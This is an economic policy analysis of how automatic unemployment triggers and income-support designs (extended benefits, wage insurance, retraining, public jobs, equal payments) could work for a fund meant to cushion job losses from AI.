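The economist Claudia Sahm proposed the best-known recession trigger in 2019, as a way to start stimulus payments automatically. It takes the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months, *U*, and compares it with the lowest such average in the previous 12 months. The trigger is on when

*U now − lowest U in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points*

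If the trigger measures the rise in the unemployment rate rather than its level, policymakers don't have to decide what rate is normal. The trigger works equally well whether the rate starts at 3.5 percent or 6 percent.

Extended Benefits, the program Congress created in 1970, gives 13 or 20 more weeks of payments to people who have used up their regular ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2024). Each state turns the program on or off separately. Two of its triggers use the *insured unemployment rate*, which is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. The program starts in a state when one of these conditions holds:

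- The insured rate averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 120 percent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. Every state must use this trigger.
- The insured rate averages at least 6 percent, whatever it was in earlier years. States may choose to use this trigger.
- The ordinary unemployment rate averages at least 6.5 percent over three months and is at least 110 percent of its level in the same months of either of the previous two years. This is also optional. At 8 percent, workers get 20 weeks instead of 13.

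The comparison with earlier years is called the *look-back*. Once benefits stop in a state, they cannot start again for 13 weeks. The federal government normally pays half the cost and the state pays the rest, so a state that adopts an optional trigger takes on additional costs.

### How the triggers performed in 2008 and 2020

The dates below come from applying each rule to the national unemployment rate, as later revised. The Extended Benefits dates are for a hypothetical state that used the 6.5 percent trigger and had the same unemployment rate as the country. Each date is the month the data cover, and the BLS publishes those data early in the following month.

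| Trigger | On | Off | Unemployment rate when it went off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahm indicator, 2008 recession | February 2008 | June 2010 | 9.4 percent |
| Extended Benefits, 2008 recession | December 2008 | March 2011 | 9.0 percent |
| Sahm indicator, pandemic | April 2020 | April 2021 | 6.1 percent |
| Extended Benefits, pandemic | April 2020 | February 2021 | 6.2 percent |

The Sahm indicator reached its threshold with the figures for February 2008, when the three-month average was 4.97 percent, compared with a low of 4.43 percent the previous spring. That was nine months before the committee of economists that dates US recessions announced that one had begun. (With the figures available at the time, the indicator might have fired a month or two later.)

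Extended Benefits would have started ten months after the Sahm indicator crossed its threshold, and only in a state that had adopted the optional trigger, which most had not. A state relying on the mandatory trigger might not have qualified at all. In 2009 the national insured unemployment rate barely reached 5 percent while the ordinary unemployment rate passed 9 percent, because the insured rate leaves out the many jobless people who do not qualify for regular benefits or have used them up. Many states adopted the optional 6.5 percent trigger only after Congress temporarily took over the full cost in February 2009. Anthropic, citing the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and John Coglianese, notes that the program's triggers can activate late and unevenly, and its framework suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states.

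In 2020 both rules fired with the April figures, which came out on May 8. The March survey had covered a week just before most workplaces closed, so it showed an unemployment rate of only 4.4 percent. Weekly benefit claims gave a much earlier warning. About 3 million people filed for benefits in the week ending March 21, and the Labor Department published the figure five days later. The compulsory trigger averages weekly claims data over 13 weeks, so on national figures it would not have fired until the start of May, when about 15 percent of insured workers were already claiming. For a sudden wave of layoffs, a four-week average of claims would work better than either rule.

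The Sahm indicator has crossed its threshold early in every US recession since 1970, but it also crossed it in July 2024, when no recession followed. Unemployment had risen largely because new workers, many of them immigrants, were joining the labor force faster than employers were hiring them. The indicator was back below the threshold by October. This false alarm would have cost a fund fairly little if payments had also stopped by then, but the indicator does not distinguish lost jobs from a growing supply of workers.

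### The thresholds proposed for AI

Most proposals for helping workers through an AI shock include some kind of threshold, though few give all the details a law would need.

Senator Ron Wyden's proposal is the most precise. His draft Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, announced in October 2026, builds on an earlier bill, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). That earlier bill, the US Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), would replace the optional triggers of Extended Benefits and drop the look-back. Benefits would last 13 extra weeks when the three-month average unemployment rate, either in the state or nationally, reached 5.5 percent. They would also start whenever the national average rose 0.5 points above its low of the previous 12 months, which is the Sahm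 indicator.

The extra weeks would increase to 26 when unemployment reached 6.5 percent, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. The federal government would pay the whole cost, which would remove a state's main reason to refuse.

Press reports may understate the top tier of the October draft. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported that benefits could last 52 weeks at 8.5 percent unemployment, compared with up to 26 now, and *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (CBS News, 2026) described this as a doubling. In the 2025 bill, however, the 52 weeks are added to 26 regular weeks, for a total of 78. The Senate draft's sections on triggers and extra weeks have the same titles as those in the 2025 bill, so its total is probably 78 weeks too.

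Senator Brian Schatz has planned a bill that would start a government-wide federal response if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*. Agencies, regulators and loan programs would then have to prioritize employment in their decisions. Past unemployment would have met this threshold around the end of 2008 and in the fall of 2020, ten and five months, respectively, after the Sahm indicator fired.

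Anthropic sorts its recommendations by the severity of the disruption, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger. Its first tier is a labor market with about 5 percent unemployment and a lot of churn, its second is about 10 percent unemployment, and its third is anything above historical peaks. The tiers work as planning scenarios but would make poor triggers. Unemployment reached 10 percent in only one month of the 2008 recession and its aftermath, October 2009, which was 20 months after the Sahm indicator crossed its threshold. The third tier is ambiguous because the historical peak could be 10.8 percent (1982), 14.8 percent (April 2020) or about 25 percent (1933).

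OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds", but it doesn't specify what to measure or where to set the thresholds. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner give two example triggers, also without numbers. One would start a program like Trade Adjustment Assistance if unemployment stayed above a set level. The other would have the government begin buying company shares if the capital share of income, the part that goes to owners rather than workers, rose above a set level.

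### Three hard cases

An AI fund could face a hiring freeze that leaves unemployment low, a recession that AI did not cause, or job losses confined to a few occupations. The table shows whether each proposal would start payments in each case.

| Proposal | Hiring freeze, low unemployment | Recession AI did not cause | Losses in a few occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schatz | No | Yes, if the rate stays above 5.5 percent | No |
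| Wyden, 2025 bill | Only if unemployment rises half a point within a year | Yes, early | Only in a state where the jobs cluster |
| Anthropic's tiers | Only if officials act on other signals | Yes, if it is deep | No |
| OpenAI | Depends on the measure | No, if officials can identify the cause | Possibly |
| Dynan and colleagues, unemployment | No | Yes, if it lasts | No |
| Dynan and colleagues, capital share | Possibly, after some years | Not at first | No |

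The hiring freeze matters most because reduced hiring is the effect researchers have found so far. Suppose it leaves 400,000 more graduates without jobs in a year. If all of them look for work, the unemployment rate in a labor force of 170 million rises by about a quarter of a percentage point, half the rise that triggers the Sahm indicator. If half of them go back to school or give up looking, it rises by about an eighth of a point.

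The Sahm indicator can miss a slow loss of jobs, however large the total becomes. It turns on when unemployment is at least half a percentage point above its low of the past year, so a steady rise of less than half a point a year, or about 850,000 people, never triggers it. In the scenario from Dynan and colleagues where new jobs replace lost ones, unemployment ends up one point higher, but it would rise too gradually to trigger the indicator.

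Even losing one in five white-collar jobs in four years might not trigger the indicator. Those losses, 1.6 million jobs a year, would raise the unemployment rate by 0.94 percentage points a year if everyone affected stayed unemployed and kept looking for work, and the indicator would be triggered in about the eighth month. If half found other work or left the labor force, the rate would rise by 0.47 points a year and the indicator would never be triggered.

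The simplest remedy is to measure employment as well as unemployment. In the earlier example of 100 adults, the share with jobs falls from 60 to 58 percent when AI displaces two workers, whether or not they look for new jobs. A trigger should use the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, which retirement hardly affects, and a separate share for people in their early twenties, who have fared worst in exposed occupations. Both figures come from the same monthly survey as the unemployment rate. The measure for young people would be noisy, so it would need to be averaged over a longer period. It would also fall if more of them stayed in college.

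Anthropic recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income, which would help detect the hiring freeze. Using them to start payments automatically is harder. Average wages can rise when employers stop hiring beginners, because the average then includes fewer low-paid workers. The labor share is published quarterly, and its revisions are larger than those to the unemployment rate.

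The capital share would probably not trigger payments at the start of an ordinary recession, because profits usually fall then. But it could rise during the recovery for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did after 2009. It could also fail to rise when AI causes job losses. In the scenario from Dynan and colleagues where 3 million more people are out of work, the split between labor and capital is assumed not to change, because the gains go to high earners as well as owners.

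Job losses in a few occupations would barely change the national unemployment rate. If an occupation with 2 million workers lost a quarter of them, and all 500,000 remained unemployed, the rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points. A trigger based on state unemployment rates would help if the jobs were concentrated, as call center jobs are in some cities, but bookkeepers and junior programmers work throughout the country.

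The household survey cannot measure unemployment in a single occupation well, because it reaches only about 600 people from an occupation of 2 million each month. At 4 percent unemployment, about 24 of them would be out of work, and at 6 percent about 36. Chance alone could produce that difference. States report the former occupations of people claiming unemployment benefits, so a trigger could use those counts, though they leave out graduates who never had a job.

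The triggers work best in ordinary recessions, when an AI fund might not want to pay. Output falls along with employment in most recessions, so the fund could require a second signal and pay only when employment drops while output keeps rising. That rule would have kept it closed in 2008 and 2020. However, if laid-off office workers cut their spending enough to reduce output, the rule would block payments in the most damaging kind of AI shock. The fund could instead open whenever unemployment rose sharply, regardless of output, but then it would pay in ordinary recessions too.

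### Whether anyone can tell that AI caused a layoff

OpenAI's thresholds depend on measuring displacement by AI, and so would any fund that paid only for job losses that AI caused. That requires an answer to what each worker's employer would have done without AI, which nobody observes. AI can cost people their jobs in several ways, and they leave different traces:

- An insurer uses AI to process claims and dismisses the staff who did it. The employer knows the cause.
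- A translation agency closes because its customers now use AI themselves. The employer records a loss of business.
- A software company lays people off to pay for data centers. AI is the reason for the layoffs, though it may not do any of the work.
- A bank merges two branches and lets a clerk go. AI had nothing to do with it, but she cannot find another job because other employers have stopped hiring clerks.

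Asking employers on a form whether AI caused a layoff would probably identify the first case and might identify the third. It would miss the clerk, whose long unemployment AI did cause.

Employers may also answer in their own interest. The French Treasury observed that some blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because it sounds better than admitting to falling sales. Employers would have a reason to deny AI layoffs if a fund charged them for each one. If the fund instead paid extra to workers displaced by AI at no cost to their employer, a company could attribute every dismissal to AI to get its workers free severance pay. A limited test of employer reporting began in March 2025, when New York State added a question about AI and automation to the notices that employers must file before large layoffs. No employer answered yes in the first months.

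The closest precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, where the Labor Department had to decide whether imports had contributed importantly to a group's layoffs. The department could at least consult customs records. Dynan and colleagues expect AI to be especially hard to separate from other causes because its effects reach across the whole economy. They also ask whether it is fair to help people displaced by AI but not those who lost jobs to other technologies or to trade. Two clerks with the same experience face the same job market even if software replaced one and the other was dismissed in a merger.

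Researchers can sometimes estimate AI's effect on a group of workers even when they can't explain one person's layoff. A fund could use the payroll comparison by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and start paying when employment in exposed occupations fell far enough behind employment in less exposed ones. This would detect a hiring freeze. But other economists dispute what causes the gap. That makes it a bad legal trigger, because whoever loses from the decision will challenge the method.

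### Ignoring the cause or depending on it

The fund could instead use a *cause-blind* trigger, which starts payments when enough people lose work for any reason. This relies on simple, official measures that are hard to dispute. The Economic Policy Institute favors this approach, and Dynan and colleagues say one advantage of unemployment insurance is that nobody has to determine why a worker lost a job.

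A trigger that ignores the cause of job losses costs more, because the fund would pay out in every recession, about once every seven or eight years, even if AI never caused a shock. Someone would have to refill the reserve each time, and states have been slow to refill even the funds they use every year.

Dynan and colleagues describe a middle course for wage insurance, which would limit help to workers who lost jobs through a large structural change. They suggest three kinds of evidence:

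- *Mass layoffs.* Federal law already makes large employers give 60 days' notice of many of them, so the signal comes early. Small employers and hiring freezes escape it.
- *Falling employment in the worker's occupation.* This would cover the bank clerk whatever her employer's reason. The detailed official figures come out once a year and combine three years of surveys, so a sudden collapse would show up late and look smaller than it was.
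- *A large fall in earnings in the next job.* This measures the harm directly, but only after the worker has found another job.

These tests are better suited to deciding who gets extra help than to starting a fund. A late signal about one occupation does little harm if ordinary benefits have already begun. Similarly, the Wyden draft's triggers for longer unemployment benefits don't depend on why jobs were lost, and only its separate Transition Wages program requires officials to decide whether AI displaced a worker. If they wrongly decided it hadn't, she would lose some retraining support but keep her unemployment benefits.

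The six bills in Congress that GovAI reviewed, from March 2025 to March 2026, mainly concern data collection and training, and GovAI asks whether employers and officials can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, addresses this question most directly. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report each quarter how many people AI had led them to lay off, hire or retrain, and how many positions it had led them to leave unfilled. The count of unfilled positions would be valuable because no current US statistic captures a decision not to hire. It would also be the easiest figure to get wrong, since a company may never have advertised the position.

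Anthropic wants reporting requirements to cover AI developers as well, including itself. It prefers measures that officials can observe directly, such as how much firms use AI and how productivity differs between heavy and light users. These measures could give early warning because a firm normally starts using AI before it cuts jobs. But they don't measure job losses, and many firms that use AI heavily may keep all their staff.

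Reported data of this kind should inform forecasts and future changes to the law, but should not trigger payments. Employers have little reason to lie about AI on a form if nothing depends on their answer, but the data get worse once payments depend on it.

A reasonable design would start payments when any one of three signals appears, whether or not AI caused the job losses: a jump in weekly unemployment insurance claims, a rise in the unemployment rate like the one the Sahm rule detects, or a sustained fall in the share of adults aged 25 to 54 with jobs. Using several signals makes the fund less likely to miss a shock, but it also causes more false alarms. The fund could limit the damage from false alarms by making the first payments small and increasing them only if the signals persisted.

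### When to stop

A trigger that measures a rise in unemployment eventually turns off once the rate stops rising, even if it stays high. Suppose unemployment climbs from 4 percent to 8 percent over a year and stays there. Twelve months after the climb ends, the lowest rate of the past year is almost 8 percent, so the Sahm indicator falls below its threshold even though unemployment hasn't fallen. The Extended Benefits trigger uses a two-year look-back, which delays the same result by about another year.

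After 2008, measures based on changes in unemployment turned off while unemployment was still high. On national figures, the Sahm indicator turned off in June 2010, when unemployment was 9.4 percent. Extended Benefits would have ended in March 2011, at 9.0 percent, because that was less than 110 percent of the rate two years earlier. Congress anticipated this and in December 2010 let states look back three years instead of two, which would have kept benefits going for another 11 months, until February 2012, when the rate was 8.3 percent. Separate emergency benefits depended on repeated votes in Congress, and Senator Bennet's office (2024) recalls that they lapsed when unemployment was nearly 10 percent.

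Another defect of the insured unemployment rate is that it counts only people on regular benefits, which last up to 26 weeks in most states. In a long slump, people use up those benefits and drop out of the count, which lowers the rate even though they are still out of work. The 2025 Wyden bill would correct this by also counting people on extended benefits.

The bill pairs its Sahm-type trigger with a stopping rule that does not depend on the previous year's rate. Payments under that trigger would stop only when the three-month average

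- had fallen for at least two months in a row,
- was below 5.5 percent, and
- was less than 1.5 points above its level when payments began.

The first two conditions resemble a rule that Representative Don Beyer's office wrote during the pandemic in *Worker Relief And Security Act Specs*. In the 2008 recession, that rule would have started payments in February 2008 and stopped them in April 2015, almost five years after the Sahm indicator turned off. In the pandemic, it would have stopped them in August 2021.

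The third condition can delay the end of payments only if average unemployment was below 4 percent when the trigger fired, because otherwise the 5.5 percent condition is stricter. When the trigger fired in April 2020, the average had already jumped to 7.6 percent, so the third condition would have allowed payments to stop at any average below 9.1 percent. Comparing unemployment with its rate before the shock would work better.

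The first condition could keep payments going too long after a small rise in unemployment. If unemployment went from 3.8 to 4.4 percent and stayed there, the average would fall for two months in a row only by chance. The fund could go on paying for some time even though most economists consider 4.4 percent unemployment healthy.

Payments also need to end gradually for the people already receiving them. Under Extended Benefits, someone halfway through her extra weeks can lose the rest when her state's trigger turns off. The text of the 2025 bill would let her continue for at most six months, although according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Bennet's office, she could claim until she had used up her entitlement.

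OpenAI's proposal is vaguer about when extra support should end. According to The Next Web (2026), the support would phase out when conditions stabilize. But unemployment can be stable and still high, as in 2010, when the U.S. rate stayed above 9 percent.

If AI permanently raised the normal unemployment rate from 4 to 6 percent, a trigger set at a fixed level such as 5.5 percent would stay on indefinitely, and the reserve would run out while the law still required payments. A fixed level could also stop payments too early, because the unemployment rate falls when people stop looking for work. In April 2015, when the 2025 bill's rule would have stopped payments, about 77 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs, 3 percentage points less than in early 2007. The share did not return to its early 2007 level until 2019.

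A slow recovery and a permanent loss look the same for the first few years, so no single threshold can distinguish them. The law could set separate limits for the workers and for the fund. Workers would receive payments as long as employment stayed well below its level before the shock. The reserve would cover those payments for a fixed period, perhaps three years, and its share would then shrink on dates set in advance. By then Congress would have to provide permanent revenue or let the benefits shrink too, and it would have three years of data on whether the jobs were coming back.

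## Who should be paid, how much and for how long

When a trigger opens the fund, officials have to divide the money among people who have lost different things. A laid-off accountant loses her salary, and if she then finds a lower-paid job, she may permanently earn less than before. A graduate whom nobody hired has a loss that payroll records don't show.

Governments have five main ways to pay such people. The table gives one version of each. The amounts are illustrative, though the retraining terms follow Trade Adjustment Assistance, and the wage insurance terms follow a 2005 proposal discussed below.

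| Payment | Loss it insures | Who qualifies | Monthly amount | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Salary while out of work | Job seekers who have used up 26 weeks of regular benefits | Half of old pay, up to $2,600 | After 52 extra weeks, or on starting a job |
| Wage insurance | Lower pay in the next job | People laid off after at least two years in a job and rehired for less | Half the gap in pay, up to $833 | Two years after the new job starts |
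| Paid retraining | Skills that employers no longer want | Laid-off workers in an approved course | The unemployment benefit, plus tuition | When the course ends, or after 130 weeks in all |
| Public job | The lack of any job to take | Anyone out of work for six months | About $3,100, for full-time work at $18 an hour | After 12 months |
| Equal payments | No particular loss | Every adult | $1,000 | Never |

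### Longer unemployment benefits

Unemployment insurance generally leaves out graduates who were never hired, the self-employed and some part-time workers, as Equitable Growth points out. Senator Wyden's October 2026 bill would cover more kinds of workers, according to Blake. A draft that he and Senator Michael Bennet published in 2021 went further and would have offered $250 a week to job seekers who did not qualify for regular benefits. A fund would need a similar benefit to reach graduates who have never had a job.

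Well-paid workers qualify, but a cap limits their benefits. The cap ranges from under $300 a week in a few states to more than $1,000 in others. With a cap of $600 a week (the $2,600 a month in the table), someone who earned $90,000 a year gets about a third of her old salary.

The best evidence for paying benefits longer comes from bank records. In *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019), Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel followed JPMorgan Chase customers who received unemployment benefits. Their spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 6 percent when they lost their jobs, then by less than 1 percent a month while benefits lasted. Spending dropped immediately by about 12 percent when the benefits ran out. People had not saved for this, even though they knew the date in advance. Ganong and Noel calculated that extending benefits steadies spending about four times as much as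 raising them.

People look less hard for work while they receive benefits, which is the usual objection to paying them, but the size of the effect varies. In April 2011 Missouri cut the maximum length of benefits by 16 weeks for new claimants. Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas compared people who claimed just before and just after the change, and found that each month of benefits removed shortened the time out of work by about a week. In Germany, where older workers could claim for longer, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender compared people just above and just below the age cutoffs. They found that each extra month of benefits lengthened the time out of work by three or four days.

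Eight extra months of benefits would add roughly one to two months to a typical job search. The effect on total unemployment is smaller when jobs are scarce, because if one person turns down a job, someone else takes it. Jesse Rothstein estimated that the extensions after the 2007–09 recession, which lengthened benefits to as much as 99 weeks, raised the unemployment rate in early 2011 by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. At least half of that increase came from people who kept looking for work instead of giving up.

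State offices might not be able to make the payments. When the pandemic closed workplaces, new unemployment claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, according to NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026). Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, largely because many states' computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's old pay in time. Most recipients received more than they had earned at work. A fund meant to replace a set share of wages needs a system for calculating that share before the shock.

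Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes letting laid-off workers choose between the state's fund and one run by a union or worker center, which would also handle retraining and job matching. He argues that worker organizations know better what their members need and would grow by serving them. But a fund for call center staff, for example, could lose most of its contributors in the same year it has to pay them, so the state would have to guarantee its benefits.

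### Wage insurance

Wage insurance starts only when a displaced worker takes a job that pays less than the old one. It covers the loss that unemployment benefits do not, and it rewards going back to work. Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) presented it as a way to help lower-income workers move quickly into new jobs.

The United States has tried wage insurance on a small scale. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 or over who lost jobs to trade could receive half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. The total could not exceed $10,000, and the new job had to pay less than $50,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, compares workers who were just old enough to qualify when they lost their jobs with workers who were slightly too young.

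Over the next two years, the eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, mainly because they went back to work sooner. The economists concluded that the program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits.

Earlier results from other countries are much weaker. In the 1990s, Canada's Earnings Supplement Project offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75 percent of their lost pay for two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. The offer raised the share in full-time work by only about 4 percentage points and saved almost nothing on unemployment benefits. Most people who received the offer never collected a payment. Until 2011, Germany topped up the pay of older workers who took lower-paid jobs, and evaluators found few takers and no clear effect on employment.

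The American study has the most detailed records, but its subjects were around 50 and mostly from factories. The Canadian experiment covered a wider range of workers and assigned the offer at random, which makes its results hard to dismiss. A fund's designers could reasonably expect wage insurance to replace some lost income, and treat a faster return to work as a possible extra benefit. In a severe shock, wage insurance would do little for people who can't find a job, because it pays only those who find one.

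Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has promoted wage insurance for more than two decades. His *Wage insurance* (2016) presented it as a policy that both parties could support. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (fall 2026), he proposed a costed scheme for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

A 2005 proposal by Lael Brainard, Robert Litan and Nicholas Warren shows how to price insurance against lost earnings. It would have paid full-time workers with at least two years in their old job half of their lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year, for two years after a layoff. They estimated the cost at about $3.5 billion a year, or $25 for each worker in the country. The $25 is an ordinary insurance premium, the expected payments in a year divided among everyone the scheme covers.

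The insurance premium depends heavily on the number of claims. If each worker who qualifies collects $14,000 in total, the premium is $140 per worker when 1 percent of workers qualify each year and $700 when 5 percent do. A premium based on a decade with few claims would be far too low in a year with many, so the scheme would need a reserve or a lender.

### Retraining under Trade Adjustment Assistance

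Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, but the government approved no petitions until late 1969. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and the program eventually offered tuition, help with moving and up to 130 weeks of income support, including regular unemployment benefits. It still failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). A group of workers, or someone acting for them, had to file a petition and wait for the Labor Department to investigate, and people who had never heard of the program did not file.

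Early evaluations were discouraging. A 2012 study for the Labor Department by the research firm Mathematica found that participants earned less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs. Meyers and Besanko's *Adjusting to Automation* reported that only 37 percent of participants who received training found work in the occupation they had trained for.

Comparisons like Mathematica's can mislead because workers with the worst prospects may be the most likely to enroll. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* avoids this problem by comparing similar workers whose petitions went to lenient or strict investigators, using records on about 300,000 people. The comparison works because the Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random.

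Workers whose petitions succeeded gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers whose petitions had failed. Some of the gain came from higher pay and some from staying in the labor force. The yearly gain shrank, however, and was gone by the tenth year.

Hyman's result suggests that retraining is worthwhile for workers in declining industries, with larger gains than most job-training studies find, though the gains faded within ten years. They could be smaller after an AI shock. Trade with China did not threaten the nursing and trucking jobs that factory workers trained for, but AI may reach the next occupation before a bookkeeper finishes training for it. A fund could lower that risk by paying for short courses and by tying tuition to jobs that local employers have agreed to fill, though few employers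 will promise that during a wave of layoffs.

### Public jobs and equal payments

Public employment addresses the possibility that there may be no private job to train for. Representative Greg Casar's 2026 House bill would create jobs if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A Miami Herald column suggested letting people choose a public job instead of unemployment benefits, perhaps starting with a larger AmeriCorps, the federal service program.

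A government can create public jobs quickly. In the winter of 1933–34, the Civil Works Administration put about four million Americans to work in roughly two months, then closed in the spring. They mostly built and repaired roads, schools and parks. Finding useful work for four million former office staff would be harder, and the government would also have to pay for supervisors and materials.

Public jobs have a poor record of leading to private ones. In *What Works?* (2018), David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined the results of about 200 studies of employment programs and found that public-sector jobs had small or even negative effects on people's later employment. That would matter less if private employers weren't hiring anyway. Participants were also earning a wage and doing useful work in the meantime. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) points out that replacing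 someone's income does not replace the purpose and social connection of a job.

If everyone receives an equal payment, nobody has to prove that she lost a job, that AI caused the loss or that she is looking for work. People also keep the money when they take a new job, though they may still work somewhat less. In an experiment by the nonprofit OpenResearch, 1,000 low-income adults received $1,000 a month for three years while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The $1,000 group was 2 percentage points less likely to be working and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week.

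Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues in *On AI* (2026) that equal payments were designed to help people live with permanently higher joblessness, and that governments should aim for full employment instead. He sees the newer "AI dividend" plans as versions of the same idea. Solon and Gramm make the opposite complaint in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*. They oppose a guaranteed income, new training programs and unemployment aid because they think past safety nets failed and new ones could idle millions of workers. The evidence above supports them on some training programs but contradicts them on how large an effect longer benefits have.

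### One displaced worker under three designs

For example, an accountant who earns $90,000 might lose her job, spend 14 months out of work and then start a new job at $60,000. She would lose $7,500 a month while out of work, or $105,000, and another $60,000 in the first two years of the new job compared with her old salary. Her total loss over the 38 months would be $165,000.

The first design pays unemployment benefits to her for all 14 months. The second pays them for the regular 26 weeks, then pays wage insurance on the terms in the first table. The third replaces both unemployment benefits and wage insurance with $1,000 a month for every adult.

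| | Longer benefits | 26 weeks of benefits plus wage insurance | Equal payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid during 14 months out of work | $36,400 | $15,600 | $14,000 |
| Paid during two years in the new job | $0 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| Total she receives | $36,400 | $35,600 | $38,000 |
| Share of her loss replaced | 22 percent | 22 percent | 23 percent |
| Public cost per displaced worker | $36,400 | $35,600 | About $1 million |

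The two designs pay her nearly the same amount, but at different times. The second pays her nothing in months 7 to 14, when Ganong and Noel saw spending fall sharply. Under the first, her payments stop on the day she takes a job that pays a third less than her old one. Evidence from Missouri and Germany suggests that the longer benefits may cause one or two of her 14 months out of work, at a cost of $2,000 to $5,000.

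The equal payments cost so much more because they go to every adult. If 10 million of about 270 million adults are displaced, the government makes 27 payments for each one that reaches a displaced worker. Higher taxes on people who still have jobs could recover much of that money, but Congress would have to pass them.

Wage insurance would probably not pay for itself in her case, despite the American findings. Once her regular benefits have run out, the government gains about $1,300 in payroll and income taxes for each month sooner she returns to work. She would have to return 15 months sooner to cover the $20,000 cost, but she was only out of work for 14. If she would otherwise have stayed on longer benefits, the government also saves $2,600 a month, so returning about five months sooner would cover the cost.

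Trade Adjustment Assistance would have paid her no wage insurance, because her new job pays more than $50,000. That limit suited factory workers, but it would exclude many of the lawyers, programmers and accountants whose jobs are most exposed to AI.

None of these designs deals with her health insurance, which the Miami Herald column calls the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment program. Most Americans who lose a job can keep their employer's plan for 18 months if they pay the full premium. The average family premium was about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF. That is $2,250 a month, which would leave her $350 of her monthly benefit. She could buy a cheaper plan on the public marketplaces, but if the payout rule ignores health costs, the benefit will replace less of her income than it appears to.

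### When the old salary is not coming back

Tying payments to past wages makes sense for a short spell out of work. The accountant took on her mortgage when she earned $90,000, and if she is likely to earn that again, helping her keep the house avoids a costly and needless upheaval.

The case for tying benefits to previous pay is weaker after several years. Suppose AI has permanently replaced an accountant who earned $90,000 and a cashier who earned $30,000. If benefits are half of previous pay, the fund sends the accountant three times as much as the cashier, although neither has a job to go back to. Federal unemployment tax doesn't justify the difference, because employers pay it on only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay. A graduate who never got a first job would receive nothing.

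One answer is to start with a payment based on past wages and reduce it over time to a flat amount that is the same for everyone. With a floor of $1,200 a month, the rule could be

*monthly payment = $1,200 + s × (half of old pay − $1,200)*

where *s* is 1 for the first 12 months, then falls evenly to 0 over the next 24.

| Monthly payment | Months 1–12 | Month 24 | Month 36 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
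| Accountant who earned $90,000 | $3,750 | $2,475 | $1,200 |
| Cashier who earned $30,000 | $1,250 | $1,225 | $1,200 |
| Graduate with no earlier job | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

This version has no weekly cap, so it pays more at the start than the earlier designs. Over her 14 months out of work, the accountant would receive about $52,000, half of her lost salary. If she never found another job, her payment would fall by about $106 a month for two years, giving her time to sell the house or change her plans. Ganong and Noel's results support a gradual decline over a sudden stop, because people do not save for a drop in income even when they know it is coming.

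*Resilient by Design*, by the economist Ioana Marinescu, reaches a similar result with two programs. The first would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second would pay everyone a small dividend that could grow if joblessness lasted. She reasons that support should focus on insurance and on getting people back to work if the rise in unemployment is brief, and on a guaranteed income if jobs stay scarce. Because the dividend would also go to people in work, it would cost more than the taper but would not penalize anyone for taking a job.

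A weakness of the taper is the penalty on taking low-paid work. Someone on the $1,200 monthly floor who takes a part-time job at $2,000 a month gains only $800 if the payment stops. If the fund instead withdrew 50 cents for each dollar earned, she would keep $200 of the floor and gain $1,000, but the fund would then also be supporting people with jobs.

The evidence on timing also gives the taper little support. *The Optimal Timing of Unemployment Benefits* (2018), by Jonas Kolsrud, Camille Landais, Peter Nilsson and Johannes Spinnewijn, found, using Swedish records, that people's spending keeps dropping during a long spell of unemployment, so the money is worth more to them later. Benefits paid early also discouraged work at least as much as benefits paid later. The case for the taper therefore has to rest on fairness between the accountant and the cashier and on what the government can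 afford, and a lower payment to the accountant from the first month might be fairer still.

A rule based on past wages gives the least to the young, and the evidence so far suggests they are the ones losing out to AI. By contrast, automation a century ago mainly hurt people who were already telephone operators, because the young women who would otherwise have become operators found other work, as The Argument notes. That history favors generous payments to people who already hold the jobs.

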